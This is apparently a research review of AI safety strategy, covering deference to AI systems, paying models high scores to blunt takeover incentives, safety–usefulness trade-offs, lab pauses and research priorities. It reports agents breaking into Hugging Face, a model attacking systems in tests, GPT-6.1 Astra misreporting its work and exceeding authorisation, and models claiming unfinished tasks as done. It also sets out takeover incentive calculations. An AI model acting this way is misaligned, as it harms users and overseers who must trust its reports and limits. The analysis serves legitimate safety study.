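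The two experiments partly support this view. Agents did well where they had a score to improve. They did badly on Kirgis and colleagues' questions, which were closer to normal science, but the reviewers easily recognised the bad work, which is safer than having it go unnoticed. However, the reviewers had already spent months on the same questions, and a developer couldn't give that much attention to each of thousands of automated papers. The institute's researchers recommend some similar experiments, so their disagreement with Carlsmith is largely about how much improving evaluation can achieve.

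Clymer replies to a related worry, that models trained by people who don't know the answers will only repeat those people's bad opinions. He proposes grading how an agent investigates a question, such as whether it identifies the important uncertainties and revises its conclusions in response to evidence. Graders would work on subjects where they have no strong views, such as how student-loan policy affects university enrolment. Developers could then test the agents by withholding all data from after 2020 and checking whether they rediscover later findings. One commenter objected that the dangerous errors are subtle and look like good work. Clymer answered that agents trained to look for flaws would find such errors to the extent that human graders can. That still leaves the errors that human graders miss, which most concern the institute's researchers.

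### Deferring to AI systems

As AI systems become faster and more capable, human review may slow the work so much that developers stop insisting on it. Ryan Greenblatt considers this stage in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. By deference he means letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing safe successors, handling outside threats and making strategic decisions. He says that deferring in a rush would be hugely risky and that gaining more time would be much better. He considers rushed deference mainly for a situation in which developers can't gain that time.

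The systems would have to be free of scheming, and people would have to remain able to correct them. The systems would also have to do good work on confusing questions whose answers nobody can check, and show good judgment when they get little feedback from events. Greenblatt suggests aiming for the ability and judgment of top human experts, maintained over the equivalent of decades of work. He says nobody really knows what level is enough.

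The systems may not need to be perfect at the start. If they are trustworthy and competent enough, they will work on their remaining faults and build more trustworthy successors. Greenblatt calls the range of starting points from which this happens the "Basin of Good Deference", because a ball released anywhere inside a basin rolls towards the bottom. A system that starts outside the basin might neglect its faults or make a disastrous strategic choice, and its successors could then be worse. He is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but less sure how hard it is to get into.

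Greenblatt would defer only to systems slightly above the minimum ability needed for the job. More capable systems are more likely to be schemers, are harder to oversee in training, and can do more damage if they are misaligned. Extra speed is a weak reason to wait for them. Suppose people need three months to prepare for deference, and the systems then do work that would take people 20 months. Systems that work 20 times as fast as people would finish in one month, and systems 500 times as fast would finish in a little over a day, so the total would fall only from four months to about three. The weaker systems can also study whether a stronger successor would be safe, and can effectively spend much longer on this than people could.

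Keeping each new generation of AI systems trustworthy takes effort beyond making it capable. Greenblatt calls this the "deference-goodness tax" and expresses it as a fraction of the effort spent on capability. If a developer needs two months to build the next generation and the tax is 50%, the same staff and computers need three months to build it safely. A rival that is one month behind and skips the extra work would catch up. The tax could be close to zero or more than 1,000%. Greenblatt expects it to fall over time, because this work depends less on computing power and more on thinking, which AI systems will supply in abundance. The systems could also gain time by sharing safety methods with rivals or helping to negotiate a slowdown.

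Greenblatt guesses that, after a good start, such systems would have perhaps a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month. That figure assumes the good start, which is the hardest part. His plan is to rule out scheming and anything else that would make behavioural tests misleading, then build good tests, and then improve the systems until they pass. He mostly assumes that somebody has already dealt with scheming. The institute's argument is also a problem for the plan, because people would have to use performance on work they can check to judge whether to trust the systems with work that nobody can check.

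To reach this point sooner, Greenblatt would focus on improving abilities that safety work needs and companies might neglect, such as messy conceptual research and sound judgment under uncertainty. He doesn't recommend making models more useful in general, since that would also speed up dangerous capabilities.

### Giving a model the high score it wants

A fairly well-meaning model might still want high scores and so produce safety research that looks better than it is. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers promise such a model a high score on every task where they don't catch it undermining their control. The model then has less reason to cheat and can pay more attention to doing the work well.

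The post compares the wish for a high score to hunger in a dog. A hungry dog obeys a trainer who controls the food, but hunger makes it less obedient if it is out of the trainer's sight or can get food elsewhere. A model doing safety research that nobody can check is like the dog out of sight, because it may be able to earn its score without doing what the developer wants.

The proposal also makes a takeover less attractive. In the invented example at the start, the agent would attempt a takeover if the chance of success was above 40%. If a guaranteed score raises the value of its best harmless option from 10 to 99, close to the 100 it would get from a successful takeover, the threshold rises to about 99%. This works only if the developer can easily provide nearly everything the model would gain by taking over. That may be possible if the model's goal is a high score, regardless of which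 version of the model the resulting training update affects. The developer can then calculate the update and never apply it to the deployed model.

To set the payment, the developer has the model choose, on a realistic task, between a guaranteed payment and a 99% chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wants most, with a neutral outcome otherwise. The developer adjusts the payment until the model is roughly indifferent, then pays that amount throughout deployment, perhaps with a small bonus for good work. For hard-to-check research, the post suggests that the developer may do better without the bonus, because it would again give the model a reason to impress the grader.

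The post says the arrangement could fail to prevent a takeover if the model has other aims that would take a lot to satisfy, is very confident of success, or doesn't believe the developer will keep rewarding it. Aims of the first kind could even make the arrangement harmful. If a model is driven mostly by scores but also wants lasting power, satisfying its wish for scores may leave power as its main motive. The model might also put less effort into its work, though developers could test for that before using the method widely. The post presents the arrangement as a temporary measure for models that can't yet take over, and says developers should first try to avoid creating unintended wishes, ideally by slowing down.

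It offers almost no experimental evidence. The writer tried the procedure twice on Claude Opus 4.6, which generally denied having preferences of the relevant kind. The model reluctantly chose a donation to charity in one trial and refused both options in the other. These answers are hard to interpret because a model might deny wanting high scores if it expects the developer to disapprove. The writer made the donation, in keeping with the proposal, since a model has little reason to reveal what it wants to a developer that breaks its promises.

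## How much usefulness a developer gives up for safety

Most safety methods take money or time or lower the quality of the work, so a developer has to decide which ones to adopt and when to stop. Buck Shlegeris describes this decision as a trade-off in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. He assumes that a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and that it chooses the measures that remove the most risk for the usefulness lost.

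On a graph of safety against usefulness, the safety–usefulness frontier is the line through the best available combinations of measures. A developer below the line can become safer without losing any usefulness, but once it reaches the line, it has to give up some usefulness to become safer still, unless someone invents a better method.

People who want more safety can therefore try to improve the methods, so that giving up the same amount of usefulness makes the model safer than before, as Anthropic did when it made its classifiers much cheaper to run. They can also try to increase the developer's safety budget, the amount of usefulness it is willing to give up. A developer with a small budget can adopt measures that reduce usefulness only a little, while one with a very large budget might decide not to train or release a model whose risks it can't reduce.

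### Three measures and a budget

Suppose a developer is considering three measures. Measure A cuts the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points and slows the developer's work by 1%. Measure B cuts it by 4 points for a 2% slowdown, and C by 5 points for 3%. Assume that the risk reductions add together, and so do the slowdowns.

A developer that accepts a 3% slowdown does best with measures A and B, which cut the risk by 7 points. If it accepts 6%, it can use all three measures and cut the risk by 12 points. Halving the slowdown from each measure would also allow the 12-point cut, because all three would then fit within the original 3%.

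| Slowdown the developer accepts | Largest cut in risk at the original costs | Largest cut in risk at half the costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 points | 4 points |
| 2% | 4 points | 8 points |
| 3% | 7 points | 12 points |
| 6% | 12 points | 12 points |

Reducing the usefulness lost to only one measure may help much less. If C alone took away half as much usefulness, the developer could use both A and C within its limit, and would cut the risk by 8 points instead of 7. If A or B alone took away half as much, the developer would still cut the risk by only 7 points, though it would work slightly faster. Research on reducing these losses therefore adds the most safety when it lets the developer use a measure it would otherwise have skipped.

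The developer might also change how much slowdown it accepts. If it only wanted to cut the risk by 7 points, it could do that with a 1.5% slowdown once each measure's slowdown had halved, and so work faster. And real measures often overlap. If B and C catch many of the same mistakes, C might cut the risk by only 2 more points once B is in place, and all three together would cut it by 9 points, not 12.

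### What counts as safety and usefulness

The example measures usefulness as what Shlegeris calls effective serial speed, which is how fast the developer progresses towards its goals compared with how fast it would if it completely ignored the danger from its own AI. A safety measure reduces usefulness by 20% if it is as bad as slowing all the developer's staff and computers by a fifth. This definition is convenient for comparing safety measures whose drawbacks are mostly delays, such as extra testing or stricter isolation. But to decide whether a delay is worthwhile, the developer also needs to know how it affects the overall risk.

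A developer that is racing to prevent something worse can measure both safety and usefulness in terms of catastrophic risk. Safety is the chance that its own AI doesn't cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions, and usefulness is the chance that nobody else causes one. Suppose a month of extra testing lowers the risk from the developer's own AI by 2 percentage points but lets a careless rival get ahead, which raises the risk from the rival by 3 points. The testing then increases the overall risk. If the developer already weighs the two risks correctly, persuading it to give up more usefulness for safety would do harm, and only better methods would help.

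Researchers who study precautions against scheming often use another pair of definitions. Safety is how well things go if the model is a schemer, and usefulness is how well they go if it isn't. If *p* is the probability of scheming, the overall value of a deployment is

*p* × safety + (1 − *p*) × usefulness

When *p* is 10%, a precaution must add more than nine times as much safety as the usefulness it removes. Shlegeris usually simplifies this by treating safety as the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the model is scheming, because that risk would outweigh any other effect of deploying a schemer. These definitions suit a developer that doesn't know its model's motives, but they leave out misuse.

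These three pairs of definitions apply when the developer agrees with the person who wants more safety. If they disagree, Shlegeris defines usefulness as whatever the developer is trying to achieve, and safety as how good the outcome is in that person's judgment.

### A careful developer in a hurry

Shlegeris first used the trade-off model for what he calls a "rushed reasonable developer". This developer cares about the same risks as the person who wants safety and has the same beliefs about them, but can't take as long as it would like. For example, it might have a rival a year behind and expect disaster if the rival catches up. The model fits this case well because the developer itself wants to remove as much risk as it can with each week of delay.

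Better evidence helps such a developer even if its budget stays the same. Suppose a month's delay would add 1 percentage point of risk from rivals, but would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 points if the model is a schemer. The delay is worthwhile only if the probability of scheming is above 5%, so a developer that puts it at 4% won't delay. Now suppose the developer can run a test that has a one-in-five chance of raising its estimate to 16% and otherwise lowers it to 1%. It can then delay only after a bad result, when the delay would cut total risk by 2.2 points (16% of 20, minus 1). Averaged over both results, the test reduces total risk by 0.44 points.

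Shlegeris thinks this way of looking at the problem was a healthy exercise for him and Ryan Greenblatt, because AI company staff often complain that safety researchers suggest impractical measures. But he worries that it has biased him towards what people can do with little influence, and away from ways to change how companies handle the most dangerous AI.

### Does a stronger lead pay for more safety?

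Shlegeris argues that capabilities research can increase a careful developer's safety budget, meaning how much usefulness it will give up for safety. If each gain in capability is worth less to the developer than the last, a developer with more capability will give up more of it for safety.

In a hypothetical case, a developer can either keep each month of its lead or spend it on safety work that lowers the total risk by 1.5 points. The first month of lead it keeps lowers the risk from rivals by 4 points, the second by 2, the third by 1 and the fourth by half a point. With a two-month lead, it should keep both months. With a four-month lead, it should keep two and spend the other two on safety work.

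Shlegeris expects the effect to be weaker in practice than the simple argument suggests, because rivals learn from a company's products, hire its staff, hear about its work in conversation or steal it by hacking. In the invented case, suppose the developer makes a breakthrough worth two months of progress, and half of that gain leaks to its rival. The lead grows from two months to three, so the developer gains only one month to spend on safety. Its rival also reaches dangerous capabilities a month sooner. A capability advance could therefore give one company more time for safety and still leave the world with less time to prepare.

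In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a leading company has more power to pull others towards responsible practices, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's attempt to lead also causes others to race, which isn't worthwhile if even its best safety practices are inadequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still influence others from second place. He agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

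Neither of them measures how much a lead adds to safety spending or how quickly it erodes, and the argument depends on both.

### A developer that cares less about the risk

A developer may also put much less weight on catastrophic risk than the people trying to influence the developer do. It might think the risk is smaller, or care more about profit or which country leads in AI. Shlegeris calls this "limited political will".

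The trade-off model still works if well-informed people can bargain with the developer directly. Suppose valuable employees might quit, and the company is willing to accept a 3% slowdown to keep them. If the employees choose the measures, they will pick A and B from the example. If more employees join them, the company may accept a 6% slowdown. The employees are also well placed to notice whether the company keeps its word, because they work there.

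If the disagreement is only about the facts, evidence may work better than pressure, because a developer that learns its models are more dangerous than it thought will want to take more precautions. But Shlegeris expects the evidence about misalignment to stay confusing enough that developers can partly discredit concerns about it.

He still thinks a few people inside AI companies could remove a lot of risk with measures that require little sacrifice. But he has become less keen on this plan and more interested in pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices.

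### When other people choose the measures

Regulators, the public and poorly informed staff may have different beliefs about what makes AI safe. A developer under pressure from them will choose the measures that satisfy them with the least loss of usefulness, and those may not be the ones that reduce risk the most. Suppose the public demands a fourth measure, D, which is easy to see and understand but cuts the risk by only 1 point for a 3% slowdown. The developer adopts D, though the same slowdown could have cut the risk by 7 points. Doubling the pressure might only lead the developer to adopt another measure like D.

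Outside risk assessors have to concentrate on problems they can explain to their audience. Lawmakers have to specify required measures in advance, choose ones that somebody can verify, and pass them despite company lobbying.

A law that capped the yearly risk of an AI takeover would avoid much of this, since each company could meet the cap in the least burdensome way. Shlegeris doubts that governments will pass such a law. He expects companies to impose takeover risks of something like 10% or 20% a year, which regulators would find intolerable if they believed the figures. If companies did meet the cap, he would sooner suspect that the risk assessment was wrong than that the cap was too high. His percentages are personal guesses, but measuring the risk is a problem even if they are wrong.

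In such cases, he recommends asking how feasible it is to get a measure adopted, as well as how much usefulness it gives up. A company may adopt an easily explained measure with influential supporters over a more efficient one. He also favours methods that outsiders can check, because these are more likely to work at a company that isn't trying very hard. Another approach is to increase the company's general motivation to reduce risk and then direct that motivation towards useful work, though the company may put its effort into appearances instead.

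Shlegeris thinks these cases could matter more than the ones where the trade-off model works. Recent decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI show how hard it is for outsiders to tell the two kinds of case apart.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original safety policy, from 2023, set safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The company dropped that promise in February 2026.

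Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and gives competition as the reason. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

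Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its rivals. One applies if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A highly capable model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay until it matches their protections. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, it will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

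This closely resembles Shlegeris's careful developer in a hurry, whose safety budget grows with its lead. Anthropic (2026) also described costs that rise steeply as safeguards get stronger. It said it had been able to introduce its current level of safeguards at reasonable cost, but that the higher levels it had once envisaged might be impossible for a single company. Its example was a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers. The research organisation RAND has described this standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but said that this would defeat the pledge's purpose.

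A company that cared less about the risk could give the same explanation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", which would be true whether the executive feared a catastrophe or lost sales. Removing the pledge also doesn't show that Anthropic's safety spending fell in February. The pledge concerned a future situation, so removing it changed what the company might do later, but not necessarily what it was doing then.

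### OpenAI's August pause

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company used the pause to isolate its training systems better, monitor them more widely and strengthen its alignment training. OpenAI delayed its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August, and some smaller runs for longer.

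OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always intended to act if capabilities outpaced safety, which is how a careful developer would explain a pause. But Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Several senior people who had worked on safety had recently left. If Freedman is right, the pause also resembles the bargain in which valuable staff obtain concessions from a company that cares less about safety than they do. The pause also followed an embarrassing public failure, so OpenAI may have wanted to reassure customers and governments.

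All of these motives could have contributed. The pause alone doesn't show how much each one mattered, or that OpenAI was more careful than Anthropic. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, which could be true if its models or protections were different from OpenAI's.

It is also unclear how much OpenAI gave up. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, but only part of the training stopped, and the largest run stayed on hold after other work resumed. OpenAI has published no estimate of the overall slowdown or of how much the new protections reduced the risk of catastrophe.

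OpenAI reported that in a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra, the model it was preparing to release, never did. Astra was also much more capable at cybersecurity. If the test is a good guide to real behaviour, OpenAI's better training methods had improved the trade-off between usefulness and safety, at least for this kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI still warned users that its new checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks not directly related to security.

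### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version, was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing demanding tasks without help, but worse than GPT-6 Astra on two measures of alignment, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often went beyond what they had authorised. In late September, OpenAI shelved the release planned for October.

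Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain described a balance between keeping a model within its limits and preventing it from giving up lazily at an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor, but didn't meet OpenAI's standard for staying within scope or for reporting its work.

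OpenAI appears to have acted carefully when it gave up a more capable product because it failed a safety test, though the sacrifice may have been modest. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had released two other GPT-6 models the week before and said more would follow soon. Customers lost an improvement but kept the existing flagship. OpenAI might have decided differently with no other model to sell, or without a summer of public incidents beforehand.

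Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work or uses tools they haven't approved, so OpenAI could also have rejected the model on quality alone, without trading usefulness for safety. The decision was about public release, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI might use the model for its own research.

### Further delays in the autumn

OpenAI has since said that its September pause, which followed another breach of its training restrictions, really hurt its competitive position. In an essay of 30 November, described in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), it added that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. It wants shared standards so that caution doesn't put a company at a disadvantage. Not knowing what rivals do is also a problem for promises like Anthropic's, since a company can't match protections it doesn't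 know about.

On the same day, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. Amodei said the pretraining delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular danger.

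Anthropic was still willing to accept delays nine months after dropping its pledge, and it announced this less than two weeks after its shares began trading. That counts against the view that it had stopped making serious sacrifices for safety. Amodei called the delays costly but gave no figure in the news reports, and staff who move to safety work still do useful work for the company. The delays also don't show what Anthropic would do if a rival were about to overtake it, which is the case in which it no longer promises to wait.

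## Which problem researchers think should come first

Developers that have set aside staff and computing power for safety must decide which problem to work on, and so must funders and independent researchers. Researchers disagree about whether scheming or poor work by models is the greater danger, how much they can leave to commercial incentives, whether obedient models help people who want to misuse them, and whether anyone can safely get hard research out of a misaligned model.

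### Scheming or bad research

AI control is the study of how to stop a model from doing serious harm even if it is scheming. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2025) argues that this work addresses only a small part of the danger. He simplifies the future into two stages. Developers first build AI systems of roughly human ability that can greatly speed up research, and later they build a superintelligence. He expects the superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless somebody has first solved some hard technical problems, which he thinks nobody currently knows how to solve.

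In his view, the early systems directly account for little of the risk and matter mainly because developers hope to use them to solve the problems of the second stage. He thinks the most likely failure is that they produce "slop", meaning work that looks fine but is wrong. A developer can't safely test a plan for aligning a superintelligence by building one, so it mistakes a flawed plan for a solution and goes ahead.

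Wentworth describes several versions of this story. A model might flatter the safety team by arguing that the team's favourite ideas will work. The team might ask the model to attack its own proposal and receive arguments that sound convincing but have a fatal gap. A large company might carry out a simplified version of a sound plan. Or researchers might examine the model and conclude that it isn't scheming, but its research is still wrong.

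Adding more stages doesn't remove the difficulty, because each generation of AI systems has to solve the alignment problems of the next. The first generation must therefore both behave safely and start a chain of correct solutions.

Many researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% to 20%. Wentworth thinks they are really estimating the chance that an early system schemes successfully. He finds the range sensible for that event but believes most of the danger comes from other sources.

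To illustrate his view with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that an early schemer causes a catastrophe and, if none does, a 50% chance that the developer relies on fatally flawed research. The outcome is then good 45% of the time (0.9 × 0.5). Eliminating scheming would raise that to 50%, while halving the chance of flawed research would raise it to 67.5%. But each kind of work makes the other more valuable. If the chance of flawed research were only 10%, eliminating scheming would add 9 percentage points instead of 5.

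Buck Shlegeris, who developed the safety–usefulness trade-off model, replied that Wentworth had described real limitations but had not shown that control should receive less than, say, 20% of all safety effort. He thinks that preventing an early scheming AI from escaping or massively sabotaging research seems robustly good, and that sceptics have to show why it isn't. He does not estimate the benefit in detail, because doing so would require forecasting complicated events, such as whether escaped AI systems would push developers into building a superintelligence they would otherwise have avoided. He also favours research on getting good work from models that aren't scheming, but treats it as a separate problem that needs somewhat different techniques.

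About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their main disagreement but hadn't debated it. Wentworth expects scheming in early systems to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Their exchange therefore does little to help estimate either risk. It does show that ruling out scheming isn't enough, as does the UK AI Security Institute's work on undetected errors in automated research.

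Another commenter objected that better methods for getting research out of AI would speed up work on superintelligence at least as much as work on safety. Shlegeris answered that this objection applies to nearly anything that gives developers more options, but that this doesn't make it wrong. He still thinks improving the available trade-offs between safety and usefulness is a good bet.

### Dividing the effort

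An AI company employee who defended current models in the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* thinks the safety community overinvests in research on scheming compared with scalable oversight. He thinks current models don't scheme and that many people haven't adjusted their priorities to reflect this. A commenter who agreed with him would keep investing in research on scheming, but focus it on measurement and monitoring.

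Ryan Greenblatt partly agrees. He thinks the field has put too little effort into making AI systems better at conceptual work that is extremely hard to check. But he also thinks it puts too little effort into control and into model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. He has no strong view on whether the field puts too much effort into work on scheming overall.

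His rough guess is that a third of the risk comes from schemers that appear before AI systems make human researchers obsolete, and two-thirds from later systems that are more capable than the ones people should ideally have handed the work over to. Yet he tentatively suggests putting about 1.5 times as much effort into early schemers as into a good handover. He thinks a handover is significantly harder to improve without also helping people build more dangerous models.

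The larger risk can deserve less effort if work on it achieves less. Suppose every doubling of effort on a problem removes the same amount of risk. Let *r* be a problem's share of the risk, *e* the effort spent on it, and *t* its tractability, meaning the fraction of its risk that each doubling removes. The best division of a fixed total is then

*e*₁ / *e*₂ = (*r*₁ × *t*₁) / (*r*₂ × *t*₂)

If problem 1 is early scheming and problem 2 is handover, Greenblatt's risk figures make *r*₁/*r*₂ one half, so an effort ratio of 1.5 requires *t*₁ to be three times *t*₂. He doesn't give that factor of three himself, and a different assumption about diminishing returns would change it.

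| Tractability of early scheming compared with handover | Effort on early scheming | Effort on handover |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 67% |
| 1.5 times | 43% | 57% |
| 2 times | 50% | 50% |
| 3 times | 60% | 40% |

Someone could therefore accept Greenblatt's estimate of the risks and still reject his priorities. The formula also shows why Wentworth's argument doesn't refute Shlegeris. Even if early scheming were only a tenth of the risk, it would deserve 20% of the effort if it were 2.25 times as tractable as everything else.

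One reply to Greenblatt disputes this point. It compares work on handover to ordinary capabilities research, where there are many things to try even if clear successes are rare. For example, researchers could build a large collection of training tasks for automated alignment researchers. There seem to be fewer ways to reduce the risk from scheming. But the reply concedes that work on handover blends into general capabilities work, which makes it less selective and more socially awkward for a safety researcher. This is a large concession, because a training task that improves safety research and dangerous research equally may not help safety catch up.

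Other commenters questioned how far such tasks could go. People can write the tasks and recognise good answers while they are better researchers than the models. Once the models are better, people become the weak supervisors and can no longer tell whether a model is doing its best. One suggestion was to use tasks that people can't do but whose answers they can still find out, such as predicting the results of experiments, though skill at these tasks might not carry over to the rest of safety research.

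Greenblatt's figures also depend on how future models reason, because he thinks the chance of scheming is closely related to how well a model can make complex plans without writing them down. He has lowered his estimate for the period before AI systems fully automate AI research, mostly because developers have come further than he expected with models without a large hidden memory for their thoughts. In October 2024 he put the chance of scheming at about 4% for a model significantly more capable than Claude Mythos Preview but trained in basically the same way. He expected two-thirds of those schemers to be inept, leaving about a 1.3% chance of a fairly competent one. A new design with hidden reasoning would be a reason to raise the estimate.

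He now thinks misalignment is technically easier to reduce at a given level of AI ability than he once did, but he expects companies to do a worse job of reducing it. The best division of effort therefore depends partly on which problems companies will solve without outside help.

### What companies will pay for

Customers dislike AI models that oversell their work or leave it unfinished, so companies have a commercial reason to fix these problems. A charity that funds the same fixes might only replace money a company would have spent. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, therefore advise governments, foundations and other public-interest institutions to favour alignment work that reduces large-scale risk the most relative to the usefulness it adds.

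Researchers who put limiting catastrophic harm first expect companies to neglect work on it. Competition pushes each company to spend money on whatever gives it an advantage. Users soon notice when a model gets better at its job, but nobody can easily observe a fall in the risk of catastrophe. A company may also collect much of the profit from its model while bearing only part of the losses from a disaster.

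The paper's examples include preventing models from seeking more power than they need, detecting unfamiliar behaviour, and building model organisms. It doesn't recommend funding only these projects, since other funders may already have taken the best opportunities and experts disagree about which projects belong on the list. Some of the paper's reviewers disputed the examples.

Guest and colleagues also warn that alignment work can increase risk when it makes models more useful. Higher profits can pay for the next, more capable generation, and better models can help build it. A partly successful method can also lead a company to release a model too early. Suppose a release would earn the developer $1 billion and bring everyone else $1 billion in benefits. A catastrophe would cost society $100 billion, of which the developer would bear $5 billion. The developer gains from the release if the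 chance of catastrophe is below 20%, but society gains only if it is below 2%. If a new method lowers the chance from 30% to 10%, the developer releases a model it would otherwise have withheld, and society bears an expected catastrophe cost of $10 billion.

Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley" problem. One of their remedies is a licensing system that lets regulators block such releases. They still consider alignment work extremely valuable and think institutions can manage these problems.

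Hard-to-check work is a good test of how much commercial incentives will achieve. Some progress seems to happen without outside help. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was less inclined than Opus 4.5 to stop early and claim to have finished. Its context window was also five times as large, at about a million tokens, and it tended to stop early only after 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. The problem therefore affected fewer tasks, although it remained.

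But incentives are enough only if the improvements carry over to safety research, where feedback is poorer and the commercial rewards are smaller. Greenblatt is somewhat sceptical that incentives will fix faults that are hard to measure, though he isn't sure. He thinks the current faults probably slow safety research only modestly more than capabilities research, but he expects the difference to grow as companies fix the faults that matter most to customers.

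A company that wants AI systems to run its research also needs them to have good judgment, which is a reason for more optimism. But capabilities researchers eventually find out whether the next model performs better, while a plan to prevent a takeover may not be tested until failure is irreversible.

Commercial pressure might favour models that hide their faults. Companies keep training methods whose models behave well in use, and these could include a method that produces a model that exploits its scoring in training but behaves well with customers. Greenblatt points out that schemers would behave this way by default, though so would some other kinds of model. Fixing the faults customers see is therefore weak evidence that a model's underlying motives have improved.

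### Do safer scores come free with ability?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined dozens of models' scores on standard capability tests into one measure of general ability, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark followed it. Many followed it closely, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. More capable models tended to do worse on tests of hazardous knowledge, because they knew more that could be dangerous. The researchers warned that companies could present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing.

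The result suggested that researchers should work on the benchmarks whose scores don't rise with ability and leave the rest to the companies. But a correlation can't show what causes a score to rise, and it describes only the models in the sample. If a benchmark had a correlation of 0.8 with ability, differences in ability would account for about 64% of the variation in its scores (0.8²), and the remaining 36% could still include important differences in safety.

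Evidence from newer models gives less reason to expect honesty to improve with ability. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, point out that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reasoning models made up answers more often than GPT-4.5 on a test of facts about people. In the more recent tests described earlier, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Astra reported their work less honestly than their predecessors, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so more honestly. These comparisons involve only a few models and don't repeat the 2024 analysis, so they can't establish the overall correlation today. They do show that a developer can't assume a more able model will be more honest.

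Jha and colleagues also argue that making a model reliable can conflict with preventing a takeover. Reducing factual errors helps users, but a scheming model that understands its situation better might deceive its overseers more effectively. They consider the objection that the two aims rarely conflict in practice, and agree that some projects serve both, such as filtering training data and having outsiders evaluate models. But they say the claim that the aims are broadly complementary needs a positive argument, and they found none in the published literature.

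The same standard applies to claims of conflict. Jha and colleagues don't measure how much reducing factual errors would help a schemer, but propose the question for future experiments. Until someone runs those experiments, the possible conflict gives researchers reason to test each method for both effects, but little reason to stop making models more accurate.

### Misalignment or misuse

Making a model do what people want can also help people who would misuse it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, make this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that is better than humans at virtually all cognitive work. A misaligned AGI might disempower humanity because power would help it achieve its own goals. An aligned AGI would pursue the goals of some person or group, who could use it to dominate everyone else. Alignment therefore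 lowers the first risk but makes the second more serious, because people can't carry out a complicated plan with an AGI they can't direct reliably.

They think there may be ways out of this dilemma. In principle, developers could align an AGI with everyone whose interests matter morally, so that no group's interests went unprotected. Alignment also comes in degrees, and a limited amount might prevent a takeover without making the system easy to misuse.

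The risks also depend on whether a system's goals change when people's goals do. A statically aligned system has goals that match people's current goals and don't update. It is harder to redirect to a new and harmful purpose, but it may become misaligned as people's goals change. A dynamically aligned system avoids that problem by continually updating its goals to match people's, but this allows longer and more sophisticated misuse.

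Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find that, in practice, several common techniques probably raise misuse risk. Training with human feedback makes a model more helpful and accurate, including for people with harmful aims. A developer can also use this training to give the model different aims. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity, for example to make the model more honest, but it can also make the model less honest. Corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it, also makes the system easier to redirect for anyone who gains control of it.

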